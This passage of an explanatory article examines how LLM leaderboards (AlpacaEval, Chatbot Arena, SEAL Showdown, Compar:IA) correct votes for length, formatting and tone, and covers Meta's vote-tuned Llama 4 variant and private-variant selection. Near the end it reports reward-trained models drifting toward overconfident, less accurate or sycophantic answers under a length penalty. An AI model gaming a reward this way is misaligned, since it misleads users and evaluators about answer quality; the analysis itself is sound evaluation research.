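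By this standard, the regression does better than the raw win rate on detailed answers but scores the two weaker models' concise answers far too high. Extrapolation may again be the cause, since a model told to be brief gives few answers as long as the baseline's.

Matching also has drawbacks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 Turbo may write worse when it has to lengthen or shorten an answer to fit a band. Without specially written baseline answers, an analyst has to discard pairs that differ in length, which can leave very few. In a comparison of medical models, *MeditronFO* (2026) found only 6 to 50 pairs of similar length among 516 questions for four of the models.

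### Use since 2024

AlpacaEval is no longer a useful guide to the best models. Its official leaderboard was last updated in December 2024, according to Klu. But researchers still use its prompts and its length correction to compare training methods. *LSC-DPO* (2026) uses the length-controlled win rate as its main AlpacaEval measure because training on preferences can make answers longer.

The choice of measure can decide which method looks better. In *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), the new method beats a standard one, DPO, by 49.0% to 48.2% on the length-controlled rate but loses 44.8% to 47.5% on the raw rate. Such small leads mean little, since *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) puts the standard error of a raw win rate at up to 1.9 points. AlpacaEval reports a standard error of at most 0.26 points for the corrected rate, but this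 reflects only the fit of the regression, not the chance variation in which prompts are in the test.

Length can affect comparisons between much stronger models too. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), three AI judges all ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5 on raw win rate. Opus's answers were 43% shorter, and after two kinds of length adjustment, the order depended on the judge and the adjustment method. However, Qwen3-Next-80B beat the larger Qwen3-235B under every judge even after both adjustments, so its longer answers don't explain its lead.

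Judges also differ in how much they favor longer answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges in several languages, found that GPT-4o-mini favored longer answers by 11.3 points more than human annotators did, while Qwen2.5-7B favored them by 1.9 points less. The 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena therefore may not hold for other judges. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model, replaced the original judge with GPT-4.1, partly to cut costs by about 90%.

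The Olmo 3 developers say they still report the score because a small lab needs the attention that a high score brings. They don't love the style of models that do well on such benchmarks, with their heavy use of bold text, lists and emoji. "We're incentivized to maximize the benchmark—even if we don't like it," they write. AlpacaEval's correction does not cover bold text, lists or emoji, although Dubois and colleagues note that an operator could add them to the same regression.

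## Chatbot Arena's control for style

In the summer of 2024, Chatbot Arena users were puzzled that GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience suggested. That August, Li and colleagues responded with style control, which adjusts the scores for the length and formatting of answers. Style control works on people's votes, whereas AlpacaEval's earlier regression corrected an AI judge's verdicts for length alone. The site has since changed its name twice, to LMArena in 2025 and to Arena in early 2026.

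### Adding style to the regression

Style control uses four features of an answer: its length in tokens (the words and pieces of words that models process) and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The last three come from Markdown, a simple notation that websites display as formatted text. For each feature, Li and colleagues calculate a relative difference between the two answers in a battle:

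relative difference = (A's value − B's value) / (A's value + B's value)

A gap of 20 tokens gives a relative difference of 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens, where one answer is twice as long as the other. AlpacaEval's correction would treat the two gaps alike. Li and colleagues then standardize each feature, so that one unit is one standard deviation across all battles.

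The four features go into the Bradley–Terry regression next to the models' strengths:

log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + c₁ × length + c₂ × headers + c₃ × bold + c₄ × lists

The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients together. Suppose model A usually writes more than model B, by varying amounts. If A wins more often when its answer is much longer than when the two are about equally long, the regression attributes that difference to length. It pools this evidence from every pair of models into one length coefficient. The difference in strength, a − b, is then the log-odds that A would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

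In April 2025 the Arena team published a length coefficient of 0.2381. If two models are equally strong and A's answer is one standard deviation longer, the log-odds that A wins are 0.2381, which gives

1 / (1 + e^(−0.2381)) = 0.56

Being one standard deviation longer raises an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 56%, which is worth 0.2381 × 174, or about 41 points, on the chess scale. If A and B split their battles evenly and A's answers are always one standard deviation longer, then a − b must be −0.2381. The correction therefore puts A about 41 points below B, and the regression predicts that A would win only 44% of battles at equal length.

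AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, but style control uses the same one for all. Sharing the coefficient makes style control harder to manipulate. A developer who truncated a model's bad answers would gain little, because one model's battles barely change a coefficient estimated from every model's battles. But style control also assumes that extra length helps every model equally. If one model's long answers are full of useful detail and another's are padding, both lose the same number of points for each standard deviation of length.

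The coefficients also depend on which features the regression includes. The original version of the post, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), gives three sets.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

With all four features in the regression, a standard deviation of length is worth 43 points and a standard deviation of lists only 5. When length is left out, the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists. Looking only at formatting would therefore exaggerate how much voters care about lists, since most of the apparent effect belongs to length. The length coefficient could be too large for the same reason, if long answers tend to have some other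 quality that the regression leaves out.

### Ranks in 2024

These are some of the changes in overall rank that LMSYS reported in August 2024. Newer models have since replaced all those listed.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
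| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024 preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Style therefore explains part of both puzzles. GPT-4o-mini lost five places, and the two Claude models gained two and six. On hard prompts, for which Arena has a separate ranking, GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first. Li and colleagues write that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but it stayed sixth overall and moved only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

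The choice of which features to correct for affected some models' ranks. Correcting for length raised Claude 3 Opus two places, while correcting for formatting raised it eight, which suggests that its answers stood out more for their plain formatting than for their brevity.

When many models have similar scores, a model can fall many places after a modest loss of points. Five models shared sixth place before the correction for style, because Arena at the time let models share a rank if their scores were too close to separate. Arena now gives each model a unique rank and adds a "rank spread", the range of places consistent with the confidence intervals.

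### Tone and emoji

By April 2025, newer models on the site were writing noticeably more emotionally, which the four features did not capture. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji counts and tone to the regression. They had an AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sort the tone of each chatbot's replies into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive. They told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and the subject, so that a calm answer about a sad topic would still count as neutral.

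| Feature | All features | Tone and emoji only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Length still has by far the largest coefficient. Friendly answers do somewhat better than neutral or mildly negative ones. The coefficient for a very positive tone is about 50% larger when the regression leaves out length and formatting, so cheerful answers probably tend to be longer or more heavily formatted. Emoji have almost no effect of their own, but they may help make a tone "very positive", in which case the tone coefficients include part of their effect.

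When Chen and colleagues added these features, Grok-3 fell in the ranking, as did an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose high rank was controversial at the time. Claude 3.7, whose style is more sober, rose.

The researchers also calculated simple win rates for each pair of tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. These gaps look much larger than the coefficients, partly because the win rates aren't adjusted for length or for the strength of the models that tend to write cheerfully.

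Surprisingly, very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this is because some users ask for mockery, with prompts such as "Roast me". In those battles, a model that answers harshly is following instructions well. The regression has one coefficient per tone, so it can't separate a tone the user asked for from one that merely flatters.

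Chen and colleagues planned to control for tone in every category of the leaderboard, but tone may never have become part of the standard correction. When LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations that July, the data for style control consisted of token and Markdown counts, with no labels for tone.

### The default since 2025

Style control was optional at first. A copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face from April 2025 lists the uncorrected rank in the first column and the style-controlled rank in the second. Style control was evidently the default by August 26, 2025, when Arena announced an exception to it in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The changelog does not include the switch, but under Arena's April 2026 policy, its record of method changes starts in July 2025, so the switch probably happened between April and July of that year. In late October 2026, the tracking site LLM Reference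 still labeled the style-controlled text leaderboard the "default view".

Arena publishes its text, vision (questions about images), search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. Its leaderboards for web development, images and video have no style-controlled version. The company has released LMArena's ranking code, so anyone can rerun the correction on the public votes or adjust for other features.

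The exception in August 2025 was the search leaderboard, which compares models that look things up on the web. Arena had noticed that style affected votes differently there than in chat, so it returned the search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default while it studied the problem. This was a sensible response to a version of the constant-risk fallacy. If long answers win votes in chat but not in search, adjusting search scores with a coefficient estimated from chat lowers the scores of wordy models even though length hadn't helped them.

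The same thing could happen within the text leaderboard, which mixes coding, mathematics, creative writing and small talk. In an invented example, the length coefficient is 0.4 for small talk and 0 for coding, and the two are equally common. A regression on all the votes would give a coefficient of about 0.2. A model that writes long answers only to coding questions would then lose points even though the extra length had won it no votes. A model that pads its small talk would lose only about half of the advantage it gained from length. Separate regressions for each kind of prompt avoid this, but each uses fewer votes. LMArena found the coefficients fairly stable between April and July 2025, which suggests that voters' tastes didn't change much, but one coefficient still may not suit every kind of prompt.

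### Battles within a conversation

Arena also lets visitors chat with a single model of their choice. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of these chats into battles, in which two randomly chosen models answer the user's next message, and in May it began counting the votes from these battles. They raised the number of votes and brought in longer and harder prompts, but they also introduced biases toward the model on the left and toward models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

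Arena added a term to the regression for each bias on the text, vision, search and document leaderboards:

log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + style terms + p × converted chat + q × same company

The first new term accounts for the advantage of the left-hand model in converted chats. If Arena assigns sides at random, no model gains much from this bias in the long run, so the term mainly makes the estimates more precise.

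The second term corrects for an advantage that does favor particular models. Suppose company P's models wrote the earlier turns in 40% of converted chats and company Q's models in 5%, and a model gains 0.2 in log-odds when it continues a conversation from its own company. When a P model meets a Q model, the P model gains an average of (0.40 − 0.05) × 0.2 = 0.07 in log-odds, or about 12 points, only because more people had been chatting with P's models.

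The company behind the earlier conversation is a confounder in the strict sense. It affects the vote and favors some models more often than others. It is also fixed before the battle starts, so neither competing model can have caused it, and adjusting for it doesn't remove any credit a model earned in the battle. The case for calling length a confounder is weaker, and Li and colleagues admit that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation".

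The size of the correction is less certain, because a single coefficient again applies to every company. In ordinary battles, a user can continue the conversation after a vote, and the winning answer becomes part of the context for the next two models. LMArena found that Gemini models did worse in these later rounds, but the drop was much smaller when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. Results for OpenAI's models were mixed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in later rounds than in the first. If following a winning answer from the same company helps Google's models more than OpenAI's, a shared coefficient will remove too little from Google's scores and too much from OpenAI's.

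### SEAL Showdown and loading time

The data company Scale AI opened a rival leaderboard in September 2025. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat service that occasionally shows users two answers to their message, one from the model they were already using and one from an opponent. Scale's regression includes a term for being the model already in use, which serves a similar purpose to the same-company term that Arena added eight months later. The term is necessary because users choose GPT-4.1 far more often than any other model.

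Scale AI also corrects for differences in length, Markdown and loading time. A model whose answer was 2,000 tokens shorter than its opponent's won 20% of the time, and one whose answer was 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. Users also tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but says that some unmeasured factor could be responsible.

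| Model | No control | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro led the uncorrected ranking but fell to fourth because its answers were long. GPT-5 Chat took first place.

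The correction for loading time is the hardest of the three to justify. Loading time depends partly on the speed of a company's servers, which doesn't affect the quality of the answer. But "thinking" models are slow because they work through a problem before replying, which can improve the answer, so correcting for time also removes some of the credit for thinking. In the table, correcting for loading time alone moves the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh place.

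One of Scale's main findings is that thinking models do not consistently beat their ordinary versions in everyday chat. The corrected ranking is poor evidence for this because one of the corrections counts against slow models. Scale's direct comparisons of the thinking and ordinary versions of Claude models are better evidence. In those comparisons, thinking helped on difficult prompts but made little difference on easy ones, which were much more common.

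The case for the Markdown correction is more convincing. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text through the interface that Scale used, and they ranked low, as one would expect if users like formatted answers. Correcting for Markdown alone moved o3 from ninth to fifth. Scale could have avoided much of the problem by instructing every model to format its answers, but it chose to show the raw output and adjust the rankings afterward.

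### The trials Arena planned

Li and colleagues concede that style control relies on observational data, in which longer answers may also be better. They give the example of a reasoning question on which a model explains its steps, which lengthens the answer and can also improve it. AlpacaEval's correction has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with tone, since friendly answers may also tend to be better.

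The size of this error is unknown, but when careful work makes answers longer, style control fairly clearly subtracts too many points. Suppose half of the length coefficient of 0.2381 comes from better content and half from length itself. A model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than its opponents' should then lose about 21 points, but style control subtracts 41.

In 2024, Li and colleagues planned to settle such questions with randomized trials of length, Markdown and other features. More than two years later, Arena's copy of their post still lists the trials as future work. Arena's changelog up to October 26, 2026 lists many smaller changes from that period but no such trial.

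The site could test the effect of formatting fairly easily by randomly showing users either an answer with its headers, lists and bold text or the same words as plain text. Any difference in votes would then come from the formatting. Length is harder to test this way, because a shorter answer usually has less content. Randomly telling models to be brief or thorough would measure the combined effect on votes, but would not separate the effect of extra words from that of extra content.

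## Llama 4 and tuning models to win votes

In April 2025 Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, for anyone to download. In its launch announcement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Meta advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. This version ranked second on the leaderboard, but it was not the one people could download.

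Testers soon reported that Maverick did much worse elsewhere than on Arena. Meta told reporters that it experimented with many versions and that the one on Arena was optimized for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. Meta had labeled the entry "Experimental", but did not say that its results did not apply to the public model.

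Arena responded within days, saying that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It promised to tighten its rules, added the downloadable version to the site, and published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers in these battles were consistently long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. By April 12 the downloadable version ranked 32nd.

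Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions, and blamed the uneven quality on public copies that were not yet running properly. Neither point addresses the charge of tuning for votes. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that Meta had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had almost no role in Meta's language models after the first Llama, so his account is probably second-hand.

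### What style control caught and missed

With style control, the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth and scored 1307. The difference between 1417 and 1307 doesn't measure how much style had helped, because the two scores come from different rankings. The correction removed some of the tuning's effect, but anyone who relied on the corrected ranking would still have thought Maverick was one of the five best models.

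The downloadable version's 32nd place was presumably in the uncorrected ranking, the default at the time, so it isn't directly comparable with fifth place. Scores were also close together, so a small difference in score could produce a large gap in rank. Still, the two versions were so far apart that length and Markdown probably explain only part of the difference.

The rest has several possible explanations. Style control did not cover emoji or tone, and when Arena added them later that month, the experimental version fell further. The shared length coefficient may have been too small for a model tuned to please voters. The downloadable version may have lost some votes because of faulty copies. The experimental version may also have been better at chat in ways that deserve credit, such as working out what a user wanted. The ranks alone can't separate these explanations.

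The main problem was that the score belonged to a model the public couldn't get, and no regression could have fixed that. Style control doesn't account for whether the model that wrote the answers is the one the company released.

### Choosing among private variants

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that the Llama 4 case was part of a wider practice. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and others are at universities such as Princeton and Stanford. Between January and March 2025 they collected battles from the site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, and another 16 from Meta on the vision leaderboard. Some of these attributions may be wrong, because models' answers about who made them aren't always correct.

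Arena published scores only for publicly available models. A company could therefore test many variants, see their scores, and release the one that did best, while the other scores stayed unpublished.

Choosing the highest score exaggerates a model's strength, because each score is partly luck. Suppose a company enters several identical copies of one model. Their scores will differ by chance, and the highest is likely to be one that got lucky. If a copy fights n battles against evenly matched opponents and there are no ties, its score has a standard error of about

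174 × 2 / √n points

The standard error of a model's score is 6.3 points after 3,000 battles and 11 points after 1,000. If several models are equally strong, the best of 10 scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above their true strength, and the best of 50 is 2.25 above.

| Identical copies tested | Average exaggeration, 1,000 battles each | Average exaggeration, 3,000 battles each |
| --- | --- | --- |
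| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Arena replied to the study with a similar figure from its own simulation, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Ties make scores less variable, which may be why this is a little below the 14 points in the table. Singh and colleagues had claimed much larger gains. One passage gives roughly 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objects in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the result depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Arena's estimate is more convincing for the effect of luck alone.

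The researchers also submitted two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B to Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is within ordinary noise. That's true, but it doesn't refute the researchers' argument, because a company can exploit that noise by publishing only the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. That gap is a little larger than chance would usually produce.

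Arena's stronger defense is that the exaggeration fades as new votes arrive, because a variant's luck in testing doesn't carry over to later votes. If the regression combines 3,000 votes from testing with 2,000 new ones, an initial exaggeration of 11 points shrinks to about 11 × 3,000/5,000 = 6.6 points, and it keeps shrinking with more votes. But companies advertise their rank at launch, when the exaggeration is greatest.

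New votes remove only the luck from a variant's lead, so a variant that voters really do prefer will stay ahead. Arena regards this as a benefit, because it believes a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, its operators say that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

Whether the winning variant's score overstates its quality depends on why people prefer it. Suppose 27 variants differ in two unrelated ways, the quality of their content and the appeal of their presentation, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variant with the most votes will be about 28 points above average, with about 14 points from content and 14 from presentation. Collecting new votes will not reduce this lead, because voters respond to both. Style control can remove only the part of the 14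 presentation points that comes from features in its regression.

### Access to votes and prompts

Companies with more models on Arena also get more of its data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it. On some days, a single model from one of these companies appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any company may submit as many variants as the site can handle. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

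Appearing in more battles makes a model's score more precise and gives the developer more examples of what visitors ask, though it doesn't in itself raise the score. The examples are useful because some prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

To see how much the data might help, the researchers trained a small model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They had GPT-4o judge each version's answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

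| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning the model got better at the test without getting better in general. Arena replied that the experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, so it doesn't show what would happen with human voters. MMLU is also a narrow check, since a model can become more helpful in conversation without knowing more facts. The experiment does show that Arena data helps a model do well on Arena's kind of prompt, so unequal access to that data matters.

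The study also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Early retirement can distort the ranking if visitors' prompts change over time, because a retired model's score reflects only the earlier prompts, while the remaining models' scores also reflect later ones. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the order of all four changed when one model was removed halfway through, just as the second task became more common.

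### Arena's rules for unreleased models

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to permanently publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants each company could test at once, suggesting a maximum of three. Arena has done neither. Under its April 2026 policy, a company may still test several variants anonymously, see each score in private, and withdraw a variant during testing. But once testing of a public model begins, neither the company nor Arena can stop it, and Arena will publish the score.

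The policy does address what Meta did. To get a leaderboard score before a model's general release, a company must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also let Arena's visitors chat with the model directly, commit publicly to releasing it within two weeks of the score, and give Arena access for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it has tested the public version.

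Arena also marks the score of any model it tested before release as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes. In its reply to the study, Arena planned to do this only when a company tested more than 10 models in parallel, with a threshold of 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers every model tested before release but doesn't specify how many new votes are needed. Readers can see from the label that a score may be lucky, but a developer can still advertise a model's rank while its score is preliminary.

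None of these rules stops a company from tuning a model to win votes, as long as it releases the model it tuned.

### Tuning on features outside the correction

Style control removes the reward for length and Markdown, but developers can still gain from any presentation feature that the regression leaves out. Suppose a month's work could raise a model's score by 20 points through longer answers, 10 points through a friendlier tone, or 5 points through fewer errors. A developer who only wants a high rank will work on length, or on tone once the leaderboard corrects for length. The correction halves the inflation in the score, but reducing errors still earns fewer points than a friendlier tone. New York's surgeons had a similar incentive to refuse patients who were frail in ways the registry didn't record.

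Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied this kind of shift in the training of models. Developers often train a chatbot against a reward model, a second AI model that has learned from human preferences to score answers. Reward models tend to favor long answers, so a common remedy is to subtract a penalty for length:

adjusted reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

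The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, four times at each of three λ values (0, 4 and 8).

| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is guessing) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

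The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty changed neither, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues think that the penalty discourages hedging and that reward models give higher scores to answers that sound sure. Scores on MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction had worked.

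The experiment used one small model, and the fall in accuracy is much more striking than the rise in confidence. Some of the harm may come from too strong a penalty, which could remove useful content along with padding. The penalty was also a fixed amount, whereas style control uses votes to estimate how much length helps. The experiment shows that correcting one feature can make others worse, but not how often this happens on leaderboards.

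A correction can also look successful on average but fail in particular cases. The researchers retested a published method for removing length bias, using five reward models. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the method cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models favored shorter ones after the correction, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before. Style control's single length coefficient could cause a similar problem.

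Length may also be linked to flattery. In 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. A correction that favors shorter answers could therefore favor flattering ones, although Lamparth and colleagues did not test this on a leaderboard.

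They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can reliably show whether a correction worked or moved the problem elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The tester has to examine answers from models trained under the corrected score. None of the 30 published methods they surveyed came with enough evidence of this kind.

Leaderboards have one advantage, because they score the models that developers have actually tuned. But Lamparth and colleagues point out that neither Chatbot Arena nor length-controlled AlpacaEval reports how the features it doesn't correct for change in response to the correction. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. If models' answers became shorter but more sycophantic after a leaderboard began correcting for length, that would be a warning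 sign, though not proof that the correction was responsible.

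## France's Compar:IA arena and the check against other benchmarks

AlpacaEval's ranking agreed more closely with Chatbot Arena's after it was corrected for length. Chatbot Arena also ranks models by preference, so the closer agreement can't show whether the correction made AlpacaEval's ranking a better guide to what models can do. A study of Compar:IA, the French government's arena, compares adjusted and unadjusted rankings with results on tests that have right answers.

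The French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate opened Compar:IA in October 2024. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, as on Arena, and don't need an account. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that about 89% of prompts are in French and that schools and universities use the site widely. Since November 2025 the site has published a ranking based on the Bradley–Terry model.

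*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models, excluding ties. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA. The data don't identify users, so the researchers couldn't account for one person casting many votes, and their margins of error may be somewhat too small.

### Measuring what the voter saw

Users can keep chatting after they vote, and they did so in 11.2% of the battles. Because later text can't have influenced the vote, the researchers reconstructed and measured each answer as it stood when the user voted. Hospital raters similarly adjust only for illnesses that patients had on arrival. The researchers also removed hidden reasoning that the data sometimes stored with an answer.

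The study covers three groups of presentation features: formatting (bold text, headers, lists, code blocks and emoji), length in tokens, and language (readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary). Like style control, it includes the differences between the two answers in the Bradley–Terry regression, but it uses plain differences instead of relative ones, so the sizes of its coefficients are not comparable with Arena's.

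They ran the regression with formatting alone, then again with length and language added, because length can reflect completeness as well as padding. Comparing the two versions shows how much the ranking depends on the added features.

### When features overlap

The table shows how much higher a model's odds of winning are when its answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its opponent's. All the estimates adjust for which models wrote the answers.

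| Feature | Feature alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

In an otherwise even match, 27% higher odds mean a 56% chance of winning, and 11% higher odds mean 53%. In the last column, the estimate for lists is too small to distinguish from zero. That column leaves out about 10,000 battles that lack some of the language measurements. Their absence doesn't explain the drop, because the estimate for bold text is still 20.4% on the remaining battles when the regression includes only formatting.

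The estimates shrink because, as with length and lists on Arena, a feature gets some of the credit for any correlated feature that the regression leaves out. For bold text and length, with both standardized and effects measured in log-odds, the result is roughly

estimate for bold alone = effect of bold + r × effect of length

where r is the correlation between the two. If each feature really adds 0.10 and r is 0.7, bold text on its own appears to add 0.17.

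Including both features removes this error but makes each estimate less precise. The regression can separate their effects only through battles in which one answer has more bold text without being correspondingly longer. If the correlation between the features is 0.9, the margin of error for each coefficient is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were unrelated. The estimate of their combined effect remains fairly precise, and most of the uncertainty is about how much of that effect comes from each feature.

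Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller arena, *RSI Arena*, in which ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model. People voted on the chatbots, the agents used the votes for further training, and people voted again. For each round, the researchers estimated separate coefficients for the four features in Arena's style control.

| Feature | First round (795 votes) | Second round (1,096 votes) |
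| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.223 | −0.007 |
| Sum | 0.679 | 0.726 |

Between the first round and the second, bold text went from a clear advantage to none, and the coefficient for length more than doubled. The margins of error are wide, so voters' tastes may not have changed much. The sum of the coefficients barely changed, so an answer one standard deviation ahead on all four features would win 66% of otherwise even matches in the first round and 67% in the second.

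A model that writes long, heavily formatted answers therefore loses about the same number of points with either set of coefficients. The choice of set matters for models that are unusual in only one respect. If a model's answers always have one standard deviation more bold text than its opponents' but are otherwise similar, the model loses about 39 points with the first set and gains about 1 with the second.

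### Vocabulary and model habits

In the Compar:IA data, the estimates for bold text and variety of vocabulary changed least between versions of the regression. Zilinskas and colleagues measured variety as the share of distinct words within a 50-word window, averaged as the window moved through the answer. This measure was almost unrelated to length, whereas the share of distinct words in a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer and common words recur. One standard deviation more variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, a stronger link than for bold text.

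Users chose the pair of models themselves in about a fifth of the votes. With only randomly chosen pairs, the estimates for variety (16.0%) and bold text (12.4%) were close to the full results, but the estimate for length fell from 8.3% to 5.0%.

Voters may prefer answers with a more varied vocabulary because those answers contain more specific information, which takes more distinct words to express. If so, adjusting for variety removes credit for content. The researchers tried to rule out some simple versions of this explanation. When they ignored capitalized words, a rough way to exclude names, the estimate was still 13.3%.

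Much of the apparent effect of presentation comes from differences between models. Removing the terms for models' strengths from the regression raises the estimate for bold text in the full version from 11.0% to 29.1%. Models have recognizable formatting habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier that saw only an answer's Markdown, with the words blanked out, identified which chatbot had written it 73.1% of the time. If a model formatted every answer the same way, it would be hard to separate voters' liking for the model from their liking for its format.

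### Longer conversations and different tasks

Bold text mattered much less in longer conversations. When the regression included only formatting, bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning if users voted after a single prompt, and 7.4% higher odds if they voted after two or more. In the full regression, these estimates were 15.8% and 3.1%. The estimate for vocabulary fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%, a drop that could be due to chance.

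Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text and headers help a voter see an answer's structure at a glance, and that this matters less once the voter has seen how each model handles follow-up questions. They present this as a hypothesis because users choose whether to continue, and their choice may depend on the prompt or the earlier answers.

How the study counts bold passages may also contribute to the drop. It totals them over the whole conversation, and voters are less likely to notice a gap of ten when each model has already used a hundred. But length is also totaled over the conversation, and its estimate fell only from 10.9% to 7.7%, so the counting method probably isn't the whole explanation.

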